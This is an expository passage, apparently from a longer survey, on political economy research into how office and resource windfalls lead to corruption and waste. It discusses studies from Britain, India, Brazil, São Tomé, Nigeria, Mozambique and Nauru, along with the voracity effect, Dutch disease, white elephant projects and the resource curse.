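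British politicians also profited from office, but mostly in legal ways. In *MPs for Sale?*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) compared the estates of 427 parliamentary candidates who had run between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. Conservatives who narrowly won a seat left about £546,000 in 2007 prices, compared with about £298,000 for those who narrowly lost. The estimated gain was 83%, with a plausible range of 8% to 212%. Labour winners left an estimated 18% less than Labour losers, with a plausible range of 52% less to 31% more.

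Members of Parliament (MPs) were allowed to hold outside jobs, and winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a listed company. Labour MPs had the same votes in Parliament but less freedom to sell their influence. Eggers and Hainmueller argue that the trade unions, which funded Labour and sponsored many of its MPs, demanded loyalty from those MPs. This kept Labour MPs from enriching themselves but gave the unions influence. The unions may not be the whole explanation, since companies may have preferred Conservative directors.

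### Authority compared with wealth

These results fit the idea that discretion does more than wealth to make people exploit others, but they do not test it directly. Lottery prizes had no clear effect on crime, while leaders in the games often took money from their followers. But taking that money was legal, so the findings concern different kinds of behaviour. A direct test would give some people money, others authority and others both, and offer them all the same chance to profit at someone else's expense.

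Some psychologists think wealth itself makes people behave worse. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Piff and colleagues that linked higher social class to unethical behaviour. But class involves upbringing, education and status as well as money, so the study is weak evidence of how a sudden fortune would change someone's behaviour.

The Indian election data come closer to separating wealth from authority. Politicians who were already rich did not gain significantly more or less from office than poorer ones, whereas ministers gained much more than ordinary legislators. Ministers may differ from other politicians in ability or ambition, but comparing them with former ministers removes much of that difference.

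Other research from India also suggests that the money comes from specific powers. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) studied districts affected by India's opening to foreign investment in 2005, which gave officials more chances to take bribes from companies. Among politicians who had won close elections there, only those with influence over officials' transfers had unusual growth in their assets. Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, found that the annual growth of senior civil servants' assets was 10% higher after they moved to an important ministry, although their salaries were fixed. These posts were not assigned at random, so officials who were already corrupt may have sought the lucrative ones.

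A politician's private gain does not show how much the public lost, a point Lehne et al. (2017) make in a study that found politicians had intervened in the award of contracts for India's main rural road programme. Asset declarations also miss abuses that bring in no money, such as intimidating a critic or punishing a disloyal official. The election studies therefore overcome the objection that laboratory stakes are too small, but only for the use of power to get rich.

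Disclosure rules can also change who stays in power. In *Financial disclosure and political selection*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) compared Indian state elections before and after candidates had to declare their assets, relying on the fact that states vote in different years. The share of incumbents who did not run again rose by 13 percentage points once the rules applied. Those who did run were more likely to win, which suggests voters thought better of politicians who were willing to face a second declaration.

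## How windfall revenue weakens voters' hold on politicians

Asset declarations gave Indian voters a rough idea of how much richer a politician had become in office. Most voters have much less information. They see the roads, schools and clinics their government provides, and if these are poor, they have to guess whether the cause is theft or incompetence. Brollo and colleagues argue that a windfall makes this guess harder, so an official can take more without losing votes. They also argue that windfalls attract weaker challengers.

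### How a larger budget hides theft

In their model, a mayor has a budget *τ*, takes *r* and spends the rest on public services worth

*g* = *θ*(*τ* − *r*).

*θ* is the mayor's competence, meaning the value of the services that each unit of spending produces. Residents know *τ* and *g* but not *r* or *θ*, so they infer *θ* from how much they expect the mayor to take. They re-elect the mayor if *θ* seems higher than what they expect from the challenger.

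Suppose the mayor's competence is 1, the budget is 100 and residents expect the mayor to take 10. If the mayor takes exactly 10, services are worth 90 and residents correctly infer a competence of 90/90, or 1. If the mayor takes 11, services are worth 89 and residents infer a competence of 89/90, which is about 1.1% lower. With a budget of 200 and the same expected theft, taking 11 instead of 10 lowers the inferred competence by only 1/190, or about 0.5%, so the mayor gains the same amount with about half the damage to his or her reputation.

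Residents in the model expect more theft when the budget is larger, and on average they are right. But the mayor steals anyway, because there is still more to gain from taking the money than from looking slightly more competent.

A mayor keeps taking money until the gain from one more unit equals the cost in lost chances of re-election. Under the model's assumptions, that point satisfies

*τ* − *r* = *ξkV*/*α*.

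The left side is the money that remains for residents. On the right, *V* is the value to the mayor of winning another term, and *k* is the challenger's expected competence. *ξ* measures how closely mayors' possible levels of competence are bunched, which determines how many more elections mayors would lose if their reputations fell slightly. *α* is the value of a stolen unit after allowing for the risk that an audit exposes the theft.

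In the model, a lasting windfall raises *V*, because the next term's budget is also larger and offers more to steal. Mayors therefore have more reason to please voters, and residents get part of the extra money. The equation also implies that a temporary windfall is worse for residents. If the money will be gone by the next term, winning that term is worth no more than before. The amount left for residents then stays the same, and the mayor takes the whole windfall.

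A windfall also changes who runs for office. The model assumes that more capable people earn more outside politics and lose more if an audit catches them stealing, so the chance to steal is worth less to them. When the budget grows, office becomes more attractive to everyone, but especially to less capable people, so they make up a larger share of the challengers. This lowers *k*, and the mayor can take still more. Mayors who steal more also become more likely to win, because their rivals are weaker. If capable people had less to lose from being caught than others did, the prediction about challengers would reverse.

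The prediction that theft grows with the budget is more robust because it does not depend on voters being poorly informed. In older models by Robert Barro and John Ferejohn, voters may see everything an official does, but they can punish the official only by voting them out. As the budget grows, an official could steal more in a single term before losing office. Voters then have to tolerate more theft, or the official will take everything at once.

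### Corruption in Brazilian towns

The Brazilian grants are a good test because residents fund little of their town's budget themselves. In towns with fewer than 50,000 people, local taxes supply only 6% of revenue, while the population-based grants supply about 40%. Towns have to spend 15% of the grant on education and 15% on health, and the mayor largely controls the rest.

Brollo and colleagues used audits covering 1,202 mayoral terms between 2001 and 2008. Their broad measure of corruption includes rigged tenders, fraud, favouritism, inflated invoices, diverted funds and payments without proof that the work was done. Some of these may be bad administration rather than theft, so a narrower measure includes only severe violations, such as rigging a tender for a particular firm. To study challengers and re-election, they used a sample of 2,877 elections in which the mayor ran again.

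| Outcome | Average | Change when transfers rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral terms with any violation | 79% | +4.7 percentage points |
| Mayoral terms with a severe violation | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Share of audited money involved in severe violations | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayors re-elected, among those who ran | 59% | +4 points |

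The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. Given the published margins of error, the effect on severe violations could be from about 2 to 12 points, and the effect on any violation from almost nothing to about 9 points. The share of audited money involved in violations of any kind did not clearly rise.

Other federal grants paid for most of the projects the auditors examined, so the extra money seems to have made mayors less careful in general, as the model predicts, and not only with the extra money itself. Brollo and colleagues also checked some rival explanations. Mayors of towns just above a threshold did not come from different parties or have more campaign money than mayors of towns just below it. A larger budget could give auditors more contracts in which to find a fault, but that would not explain why severe violations involved a larger share of the money.

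The researchers then tested whether voters punish corruption less when the budget is larger. A lottery decided when auditors visited each town, so some voters learned the results before an election and others only afterwards. When voters learned the results before the election, a mayor's chance of re-election fell by about 20 percentage points, from an average of 41%, if the share of audited money involved in severe violations was 1.8 percentage points higher. When a town's transfers were 1.3 million reais higher, an increase of roughly 40% for the average town, this penalty shrank by 3.4 points, or about a sixth.

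That result supports the model only indirectly. In the model, voters punish theft less because they cannot see it, but these voters had an audit report. They may have forgiven a corrupt mayor because the extra money had also bought better services. The smaller penalty came mainly from mayors' decisions about whether to run again. Among those who did run, the estimated penalty was also smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant.

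The evidence on weaker challengers is mixed too. Education is only a rough measure of political ability. The drop in challengers' education was also about three times as large at the three lowest population thresholds as at the four higher ones. Larger transfers had no clear effect on the education of the mayors who won, though Brollo and colleagues suggest that voters may not have had enough time to react to the audits, which began only in 2003. When they accounted for challengers' education, the effect of transfers on corruption hardly changed. Greater temptation for the mayor in office therefore seems to explain most of the increase in corruption, although the sample was too small to separate its effect well from that of weaker challengers.

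Brollo and colleagues caution that auditors found violations in most Brazilian towns, so the results may not hold where government is more honest. But regional funds and foreign aid often go to places with weak institutions, and a windfall may weaken those institutions further.

### What residents gained

More corruption does not mean residents were worse off. Litschig and Morrison (2013), in *The Impact of Intergovernmental Transfers on Education Outcomes and Poverty Reduction*, studied the same kind of population thresholds from two decades earlier. Towns just above the first three thresholds received extra money from 1982 to 1985, which raised local spending per person by about 20%. The researchers compared these towns in 1991 with towns that had been just below the thresholds.

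Among people aged 19 to 28, who were of school age when the money arrived, average schooling was about 0.3 years higher, a gain of 7%. Literacy was about 4 percentage points higher than the 76% in the comparison towns. The poverty rate was also about 4 points lower, from a base of 64%, and the researchers calculate that better schooling could explain roughly half of that drop. Each additional year of schooling cost about $126, not far above the average of $99. If mayors had stolen or wasted most of the extra money, each additional year should have cost much more.

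Towns above the thresholds may have been slightly better off at the start, but the gains remained when Litschig and Morrison adjusted for conditions in 1980. People who had mostly finished school before the money arrived showed almost no gain, as expected if the money was the cause. The gains were also nearly the same among people who had never left their town, so newcomers do not explain them. It is less clear how the money produced the gains. Primary schools seem to have had fewer pupils per teacher, but the researchers found little sign of better housing and had no records of what towns bought.

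These gains are hard to explain if only the next election restrains mayors. The extra money was temporary, and Brazilian mayors could not serve two terms in a row at the time, so a purely selfish mayor had little reason to share it. Some mayors may have wanted to help their party or run again later, and others may have cared about their towns.

Litschig and Morrison also found that the mayor's party won the 1988 election about 10 percentage points more often in towns that had received extra money than in towns below the thresholds, where it won 17% of the time, though this estimate is imprecise. The extra money had stopped three years earlier, so it could not have attracted weaker challengers who hoped to steal it. Voters were probably rewarding the party for better services. They may have done the same for some of the mayors whom Brollo and colleagues found winning more often. A higher re-election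 rate could mean that voters have lost control of their politicians or that they are satisfied with them.

The two studies cover different periods and measure different outcomes, and both could be right. A 10% increase in the population-based grants adds about 4% to a town's revenue. As a rough calculation, suppose revenue rises from 100 to 104 and all the money involved in severe violations is stolen. Based on the audit figures, theft would rise from about 2.1 to 3.1, and the money left for residents would rise from 97.9 to 100.9. Residents would still get about three-quarters of the windfall. The true share could be lower, because auditors miss some theft and honest officials also waste money.

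The population data are another reason for doubt. Litschig and Morrison report strong evidence that someone manipulated the 1991 figures, which determined transfers for the rest of the decade and beyond. Brollo and colleagues used estimates from the national statistics agency instead of the official figures that set transfers, and found no sign of an unusual number of towns just above the thresholds.

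### Oil royalties and expected oil

Brazilian towns near offshore oil fields also receive royalties, but their residents seem to have gained much less. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared coastal towns with and without offshore oil. The oil towns received more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But household surveys and administrative records showed much smaller improvements in public services, infrastructure and household incomes than the reported spending should have produced, and in some cases none.

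Some of the missing money may have gone to corrupt officials. In their working paper, Caselli and Michaels (2009) used Brazilian media and federal police reports and found more allegations of illegal activity linked to mayors in towns with very large oil output. But journalists and police may watch rich oil towns more closely, so these allegations are weaker evidence than the random audits.

Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) also found that royalties led to a large increase in municipal employees but to no significant improvement in education or health services. Mayors had a large advantage in the first election after the boom, but it disappeared in the medium run. Voters may have needed time to notice that the extra jobs had not brought better schools or clinics. If so, a windfall can weaken voters' hold on politicians without ending it.

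Litschig and Morrison suggest two reasons grants did more for residents than royalties. Voters may know less about oil royalties than about ordinary federal transfers, and public finances may be harder to follow in a large town. Towns in the oil study averaged about 150,000 people, while those in Litschig and Morrison's study averaged 13,000. Both explanations fit the model, in which mayors can take more when voters find theft harder to detect. Neither study tested these explanations directly, and royalties may also differ from grants in other ways, such as how much they fluctuate.

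Politicians may change their behaviour before any oil money arrives. Vicente (2010), in *Does oil corrupt?*, studied São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa that announced oil discoveries between 1997 and 1999. Vicente asked households there and in Cape Verde how corruption in various public services had changed. Cape Verde is also a former Portuguese colony and had gone through similar political and economic changes, but it had no oil announcement.

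Perceived corruption rose most clearly in vote buying, customs and the award of scholarships. Relative to Cape Verde, the increases in these areas were 31% to 40% of the full rating scale. Vote buying was common in São Tomé and Príncipe, a country of about 193,000 citizens. Green reports in *Is Vote Buying Effective?* that 64% of people in one of Vicente's polls said they had seen it in their area.

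*Does Oil Corrupt?*, an earlier version of the research, argues that the discoveries made it more valuable to be in power when the oil began to flow. In the Brazilian model, a more valuable next term makes mayors behave better, because they can win it only by providing good services. In São Tomé and Príncipe, politicians could also buy votes. Making office more valuable then gives them a reason to corrupt the election itself, which makes elections a less reliable remedy for bad government.

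The evidence from the islands is weaker than that from Brazil. It comes from comparing only two countries, so any other change in one of them could explain the difference. It also depends on what people remembered years later, and talk of oil wealth may have made them more suspicious of officials who were behaving as before. Vicente tried to improve their recall by asking about events in their own lives, but their memories of corruption could still be inaccurate.

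### Oil rents in offshore accounts

If rulers steal oil money, some of it should turn up abroad. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues looked for it in confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The data show how much money residents of each country held in foreign banks each quarter from 1977 to 2010. The researchers focused on 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, that offer secrecy and legal protection for assets.

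The researchers used changes in the world oil price, which individual rulers can do little to control. When the price rises, oil-rich countries receive a windfall and oil-poor countries do not. They counted a country as oil-rich if its rents from oil and gas averaged more than 5% of GDP. They then compared oil-rich autocracies with oil-poor ones in the same quarter, and made the same comparison among all other countries.

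In oil-rich autocracies, a doubling of the oil price raised deposits in havens by an estimated 22%, or nearly 1.5% of GDP. Because a doubling also raised the GDP of oil-rich countries by about 10%, roughly 15% of the windfall seems to have ended up in these accounts. In oil-rich countries that were not autocracies, the estimated increase in deposits was 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Andersen and colleagues found this effect mainly in the most autocratic countries. Of eight groups of countries sorted by how democratic they were, only the two most autocratic showed a clear increase. The estimated response to a doubling of the price was 52% in countries with no political parties and 4% in countries with several. Fairly modest limits on rulers may therefore prevent much of this kind of theft, although countries that allow parties probably differ from those that ban them in many other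 ways.

The timing of deposits also suggests that they belong to people close to power, who have good reason to move their wealth beyond the next government's reach when they fear losing that power. In oil-rich autocracies, deposits in havens grew about 4% faster than the general trend in each of the three quarters before a scheduled election. In oil-rich countries of all kinds, they grew about 8% faster in each of the three quarters before a successful coup, though this estimate is based on only eleven coups.

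The data show account holders' countries but not their identities, so the money could belong to someone other than politicians. Andersen and colleagues argue that foreign oil companies are an unlikely explanation, because profits that a company shifts to an affiliate in a haven are recorded under the haven, not the oil-producing country. Tax evasion by ordinary citizens does not fit well either, since Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and some other large producers have no income tax. A government with too few good investments at home might save abroad, but then deposits in London or Paris should have risen as much as deposits in havens, and they did not.

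The estimate of 15% may well be too low. Bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth people keep in havens, and the main analysis leaves out accounts held through shell companies in other havens. Those accounts seem to have responded even more strongly to the oil price. But the difference between autocracies and other countries is somewhat uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers divided countries into oil-rich and oil-poor, but not when they used each country's exact dependence on oil.

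These results show what rulers may do with a windfall when almost nobody can remove them. They do not show that oil weakened voters' hold on rulers, because voters in the most autocratic countries had little hold to begin with. The lack of an effect in other countries also does not mean that their politicians are honest. A Brazilian mayor, for example, may overpay a friend's construction company without putting any money in a Swiss bank account.

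Andersen and colleagues also found no relationship between a widely used index of perceived corruption and the share of oil money that went into tax havens. People notice when a politician offers to buy their vote or a customs officer asks for a bribe, but they rarely see a transfer between a state oil company and a foreign bank. Surveys like the one in São Tomé and Príncipe may therefore miss the largest thefts.

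## How windfalls are wasted

A government can waste a windfall even if its officials steal nothing. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) reports that Nigeria's oil revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, yet average income stagnated at around $1,100 after adjusting for local prices. Corruption was part of the reason. But rival groups can also drain a budget legally, and heavy spending can damage a country's other industries. Leaders may spend faster than their ministries can manage, choose projects for the votes they bring, or borrow against money that arrives late or not at all.

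### Rival claims on one budget

When several groups can draw on the same public budget, each keeps everything it takes but pays only part of the cost. *The Voracity Effect* (Tornell and Lane, 1999) models what happens when a country with such groups becomes more productive. The groups could be provincial governments, trade unions, protected industries or networks of political patrons. They do not coordinate with one another, and courts and the constitution do little to limit their demands.

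Each group can keep its capital in the formal economy or in private holdings, such as a foreign bank account or a business that the tax office cannot reach. Capital in the formal economy earns a return of *α*, but the government can tax it to fund transfers to any group. Private holdings earn a lower return, *β*, but no other group can take them.

Suppose there are two groups, and capital earns 10% a year in the formal economy (*α*) and 6% in private holdings (*β*). A group that keeps its money in the formal economy earns 10% minus whatever the other group takes, so it does better there as long as the other group takes less than 4%. Each group can therefore take up to 4% without driving the other's money away, and each takes the full 4%. Together they take 8%, so capital in the formal economy grows by only 2% a year.

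Now suppose *α* rises to 12%. Each group can take 6% before the other would rather keep its money in private holdings. Together they take the full 12%, so growth falls to zero. The return has risen by 2 percentage points, but transfers have risen by 4. Lane and Tornell call this more-than-proportional response the voracity effect.

With *n* groups, each takes (*α* − *β*)/(*n* − 1), and capital in the formal economy grows at

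*g* = *α* − *n*(*α* − *β*)/(*n* − 1) = (*nβ* − *α*)/(*n* − 1).

A higher *α* lowers growth less when there are more groups. With five groups, the same rise from 10% to 12% reduces growth only from 5% to 4.5%. Each group has to leave room for the demands of the other four, or the formal economy will no longer be worth investing in. The formula does not apply to a single group. With no competitors, that group would keep all its capital in the formal economy, and a higher return would raise growth.

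Later economists have questioned how often this would happen. In *The voracity effect revisited*, Strulik (2012) showed that the groups could also settle on an outcome in which none moves money into private holdings and all are better off. This requires only a mild assumption about how willing people are to shift their consumption over time. Lane and Tornell's result therefore depends partly on the groups failing to reach this better outcome.

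Claeys and Maravalle argue in *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity* that the original model of the voracity effect subtracts taxes measured in one good from output measured in another. When they correct the units, a rise in export prices no longer sets off the effect, although a rise in productivity still does. This matters especially for oil, because most oil booms come from rising prices. Claeys and Maravalle also find that the effect is weaker when some groups have more bargaining power than others.

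Price booms seem to have such an effect in practice, at least in divided countries. In *Commodity Windfalls, Polarization, and Net Foreign Assets*, Arezki and Brückner (2011) studied 145 countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured windfalls by changes in world commodity prices, weighted by how much of each commodity a country usually exports. A country that expects a boom to end should save some of the money abroad, so they checked whether its foreign assets, minus its foreign debts, rose as a share of GDP.

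There was no clear change on average. The researchers then sorted countries by an index of ethnic polarization, which ranges from 0 for a country with a single group to 1 for a country with two groups of equal size. Ten equal groups score 0.36. The index suits the theory, in which two strong rivals do the most damage.

In the least polarized quarter of countries, a windfall clearly increased net foreign assets. In the most polarized quarter, the estimated gain was about a tenth as large and could have been zero. A second analysis, which also accounted for the number of ethnic groups, implied that the most polarized countries lost foreign assets. Investment fell in polarized countries, while government consumption, corruption and the risk that the state would seize property rose. Windfalls raised economic growth in the less polarized half of countries but not in the other half.

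This pattern fits the voracity theory, but ethnic groups are only a rough proxy for the unions, provinces and industries in the theory. Once Arezki and Brückner allowed the effect of a windfall to vary with a country's level of corruption, polarization no longer made a clear difference. They see this as support for the theory, because corruption is one way for powerful groups to take public money. It also means the data cannot be used to separate legal competition over the budget from theft.

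### How spending hurts other exporters

Dutch disease can occur even if a united government spends the money honestly. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) explains it using a model of a country with a booming export industry, other industries that compete with foreign firms, and services that people can buy only locally.

The boom harms the other exporters in two ways. First, the oil industry hires workers and buys equipment that these exporters need. Second, people and the government spend some of the new income on local services such as construction and haircuts. Customers cannot import these services, so builders and barbers can raise their prices, and they pay higher wages to attract staff. Exporters have to match those wages but cannot raise their own prices, which the world market sets.

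Suppose a factory sells shirts abroad for $10 each. It spends $6 per shirt on wages and $3 on imported cloth, which leaves a profit of $1. If an oil-funded building boom raises wages by 20%, the wage cost rises to $7.20 and the factory loses 20 cents on every shirt. It may close even though its workers are as productive as before.

Torfinn Harding and Anthony Venables studied trade across many countries in *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade* (2016). By their preferred estimate, each extra dollar of resource exports reduced a country's other exports by 74 cents and raised its imports by 23 cents. Manufacturing exports fell more per dollar of resource exports than those of other sectors.

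The damage can begin before a project earns anything. Warr (2006), in *The Gregory Thesis Visits the Tropics*, studied a large infrastructure project in Laos that would bring in foreign money, first to pay for construction and later as export earnings. Both flows can raise local prices and hurt people whose income depends on other exports.

While the oil lasts, the country may be better off using its oil income to import shirts, even if its own shirt industry shrinks. It will be worse off later if the oil runs out and it no longer has the factories, skills and foreign customers it would need to earn income in other ways.

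Dutch disease and the voracity effect hurt different industries. In Dutch disease, the booming industry grows at the expense of others. In Lane and Tornell's 1997 working paper *Voracity and Growth*, the industry that gets the higher price shrinks because the groups take so much out of it.

### More money than a government can use

In Nigeria, public investment rose from 3.6% of the economy outside mining in 1970 to 29.5% in 1976. The increase used up more than all of the country's additional oil income in those years, according to a study by Alan Gelb cited in *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017).

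A sudden windfall can easily give a government more money than it can spend well, because it takes years to train engineers, build ports and learn which contractors are reliable. Until then, the extra money mostly raises the price of scarce workers and materials. Officials also have less time to check each project, so more projects stall or turn out badly.

The most famous example is Nigeria's order of about 20 million tonnes of cement in the mid-1970s, when the port of Lagos could unload only about a million tonnes a year. Hundreds of ships waited offshore, and the government had to pay their owners for the delay. Even with honest officials, Nigeria could not have turned most of that cement into roads and barracks on schedule.

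Gelb found that six oil exporters had invested about half of their windfalls at home, but their growth was disappointing. Venezuela's economy stopped growing in 1979 despite the largest investment programme in its history. Falling oil prices cannot have been the cause, because prices rose steeply that year. But the six countries also had other problems, including the political motives behind many of their projects, so it is unclear how much overloaded ministries contributed to the poor growth.

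### Showpiece projects

Some bad projects are honest mistakes, but Robinson and Torvik try to explain why leaders build others that they know will fail. They call an investment a "white elephant" if it costs society more than it returns.

Zambia's state development corporation set up a battery factory in the town of Mansa, although a feasibility study had concluded it would be uneconomic there. The corporation's brick factories were so far from building sites that transport made the bricks too expensive, and builders switched to concrete blocks. In Ghana, planners wanted to send hides from a meat factory in the north to a tannery more than 500 miles south. The leather would then have travelled about 200 miles back north to a shoe factory, and the shoes another 200 miles south to the main market.

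Robinson and Torvik argue that such projects win votes because they lose money. In their model, two politicians represent different regions. Both care most about their own income but also value the income of people in their region. Before an election, the one in power chooses which projects to build, and the winner then decides whether to keep them running. Neither can win votes by promising cash, because voters know the winner would have no reason to pay it after the election.

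An unprofitable factory in the leader's own region gives its workers a reason to re-elect the leader that a profitable one does not. A rival would keep a profitable factory open for its revenue, so its workers can vote for either candidate without risking their jobs. The rival would close an unprofitable factory, but the leader would keep it running for the sake of supporters there, so the workers' jobs depend on the leader's re-election. Building this white elephant means giving up the revenue that a better project would have earned, so the leader does it only if the votes are worth more.

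If this is right, spending should shift when power changes hands. Kenya's road spending fits this. The home regions of President Jomo Kenyatta's supporters and those of his successor Daniel arap Moi's supporters each held about a third of the population. Under Kenyatta, his supporters' regions received 44% of road spending and Moi's received 32%. Within a year of Moi taking over, the share going to Kenyatta's regions had fallen to 28%. By 1986 it was 16%, while Moi's regions received 67%.

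The Kenyan figures show that leaders favour their supporters, but not that leaders prefer bad projects, since a road can be useful in either region. The factories in Zambia and Ghana fit the theory better, because leaders ignored advice or did not ask for any. But a few striking cases cannot show how common this is, and leaders may also build monuments out of vanity.

In Robinson and Torvik's model, leaders bear the full cost of what they spend, unlike the rival groups in the voracity model. Putting one person in charge of the budget could therefore end a fight over transfers but still leave the country with useless factories. Their model does not require a windfall, but a windfall makes such projects easier to afford. It may also make leaders more eager to stay in power, as the Brazilian and São Tomé studies suggest.

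### Spending before the money arrives

After Ghana found oil in 2007, President John Kufuor said, "With oil as a shot in the arm, we're going to fly." Cust and Mensah quote the remark in *Natural Resource Discoveries Citizen Expectations and Household Decisions*, a paper on how such hopes can exceed the benefits. Ghana began producing oil at the end of 2010. By 2015, after giving public workers large pay rises and borrowing heavily, the government needed a rescue programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

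An oil or gas field usually takes years to develop, but a government can borrow against it at once. Public employees expect higher pay, and ministers come under pressure to deliver something before the next election. Once revenue arrives, governments are still likely to face intense pressure to spend it on present needs instead of investing it, as Venables notes in *Using Natural Resources for Development* (2016).

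When a government borrows against a windfall before it arrives, interest can use up much of the money. Suppose a government expects $1 billion a year from a new oil or gas field, starting in five years. It borrows $500 million at the end of each year until then, at 8% interest, and repays nothing. When production is due to start, it will owe about $2.9 billion, and the annual interest of about $235 million will take less than a quarter of the expected revenue. If production starts three years late, the debt will have grown to $3.7 billion even without new loans. If the price has also halved, interest will take 59% of the revenue.

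Cust and Mihalyi, in *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, tested whether countries suffer between discovery and production. They compared growth after large oil and gas discoveries with the IMF's forecasts. In countries with weak political institutions, growth fell short of the forecasts before production started. A fight over oil revenue cannot explain this, because there was no revenue yet.

A chart in Finance & Development (2017), the IMF's magazine, shows that countries with few limits on their leaders grew more slowly on average after discovering oil than they had before. The IMF may have been too optimistic about countries that had just found oil, but forecasting errors cannot explain this slowdown. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause. Governments may have borrowed too much, but politicians may also have neglected other policies, or investors may have expected conflict.

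Mozambique shows how much harm borrowing can do. The country discovered sub-Saharan Africa's largest offshore gas field in 2009, according to Finance & Development (2017). Its economy had been growing by about 6% a year, and forecasters expected more than 7% after the find.

In 2013 and 2014, three state-owned companies in Mozambique borrowed about $2 billion from foreign lenders for tuna boats, coastal patrols and shipyards. The government guaranteed the loans without parliament's approval and kept more than half of the debt secret. When the hidden loans came to light in 2016, the IMF suspended its support. Growth fell to 3% that year, although drought and low commodity prices also hurt the economy. The fishing fleet earned very little, and auditors could not account for about $500 million of the money.

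American prosecutors later showed that bribes had helped secure the loans, so corruption was partly to blame for Mozambique's waste. But even without bribes, the country would have owed money for boats that could not pay for themselves. It exported no gas from its offshore fields until late 2022, more than six years after the scandal broke.

### Nauru's phosphate fortune

Several of these problems occurred together in Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 10,000 people. It had some of the world's richest deposits of phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer. Foreign companies and governments had mined it since the early twentieth century and paid the islanders little. Nauru became independent in 1968, bought the mining business for about A$21 million and took control of it in 1970.

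The windfall grew much larger when the world price of phosphate rose several-fold in 1974. Nauru soon had one of the highest average incomes in the world. The government charged no income tax, provided free health care and schooling, and employed most working Nauruans. Workers from Kiribati, Tuvalu and China did much of the mining.

Nauru's leaders knew that the phosphate would run out. They put part of the revenue into trust funds meant to support the island afterwards, and the funds bought hotels, offices and other property abroad. The best known was Nauru House, a 52-storey tower that opened in Melbourne in 1977. At their peak around 1991, the trusts held an estimated A$1.3 billion, or more than A$100,000 for every resident.

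Nauru's government also spent heavily on projects that brought prestige but little income. Its airline bought several jets and flew routes across the Pacific with many empty seats. In 1993 the government paid for a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. That year Australia agreed to pay Nauru A$107 million to settle a case over land mined before independence. About four-fifths of the island has been mined, and most of that land is still too rough to farm or build on.

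As phosphate exports declined in the 1990s, the government borrowed against the trusts' property to cover its deficits rather than cut spending in line with the decline. The administration changed 17 times between 1989 and 2003, which made a correction harder. By 2002 the trusts were worth an estimated A$138 million, about a tenth of their peak value.

In 2004 Nauru defaulted on its largest loans, and creditors took control of Nauru House and other properties in Australia. The national bank had run out of cash, so residents could not withdraw their savings. In 2005 an American lender seized the airline's last jet. Nauru did not have an ordinary bank branch again until 2015.

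Nauru's government rarely published the trusts' accounts, so nobody can say how much of the fortune went on overspending, how much on poor investments and how much on fraud. The country clearly received more money than its few trained administrators could manage, and it took on debts it could repay only if its assets held their value. Its frequent changes of government fit the idea that groups were competing for a common budget, but they are not a test of it. Dutch disease is harder to identify because the island had almost no other export industry to lose. But well-paid government jobs gave islanders less reason to fish or farm, and they came to rely on imported food.

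### Whether speed or size does the damage

Speed matters most when a government lacks the capacity to use the money. Nigeria's ports could have handled 20 million tonnes of cement over twenty years. Nauru could have trained more accountants and property managers if its income had risen gradually. In both cases, the same amount of money would have done less harm if the government had received or spent it more slowly.

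Governments can also waste a windfall by borrowing against it too early. In Mozambique, part of the trouble was that expectations rose immediately but gas revenue arrived slowly. A larger discovery makes the mistake worse by allowing a government to borrow more.

The voracity effect depends on the size of the windfall. In the two-group example, growth ends at zero when the return reaches 12%, whether that takes one year or ten. A slow increase would help only if the country used the time to limit what the groups could take. Showpiece projects depend mainly on how much money leaders control and how badly they need a way to tie voters to themselves. A leader could build ten unprofitable factories over a decade as easily as in one year.

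The severity of Dutch disease depends on how large the extra spending is compared with the rest of the economy and how fast it arrives. Its size determines how far wages and prices have to rise, and its speed determines how much time workers and firms have to adjust. A shirt factory with ten years' warning might buy better machines or move into a more profitable product, but one that faces a 20% wage increase in a single year may have to close.

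## How strong the resource curse is and which countries escape it

If windfalls regularly lead to theft and waste, countries with more natural resources should grow more slowly than others. Sachs and Warner (1995) tested this across much of the world in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*. They found that countries whose exports of farm products, minerals and fuels were large relative to their GDP in the early 1970s grew more slowly over the next two decades.

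In a revised version of their paper, Sachs and Warner (1997) estimated that a country whose resource exports were 16 percentage points higher as a share of GDP grew about 1.5 percentage points less each year. At that rate, if two countries started out equally rich, the one with lower resource exports would be about a third richer after 20 years. In other versions of the calculation, the loss was as low as 0.6 points a year.

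The correlation between resource wealth and slower growth remained after adjusting for openness to trade, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices. Manufacturing and services also grew more slowly in resource-rich countries, so shrinking mines and oil fields cannot be the whole explanation. But a country that grows slowly can still be richer than it would have been without the resource, because oil can raise income sharply at first and it may take decades of slow growth to cancel that gain.

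### Why the measure can mislead

Dividing resource exports by GDP can make a badly run country look rich in resources. Suppose two countries each export $1 billion of oil a year. One has few other industries and a GDP of $4 billion, while the other has built factories and has a GDP of $20 billion. Resource exports are 25% of GDP in the first country and 5% in the second. If bad government held back the first country's industries and continues to do so, its growth will stay slow. A researcher who compares the ratios may then wrongly conclude that oil caused the slow growth.

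Sachs and Warner addressed this problem by adjusting for each country's income in 1970 and, in a further check, for its growth in the 1960s. The correlation remained. Countries with more land per person, a measure that does not involve GDP, also grew more slowly. These checks weaken the objection but do not remove it, because past income and growth capture only part of what will hold a country back later.

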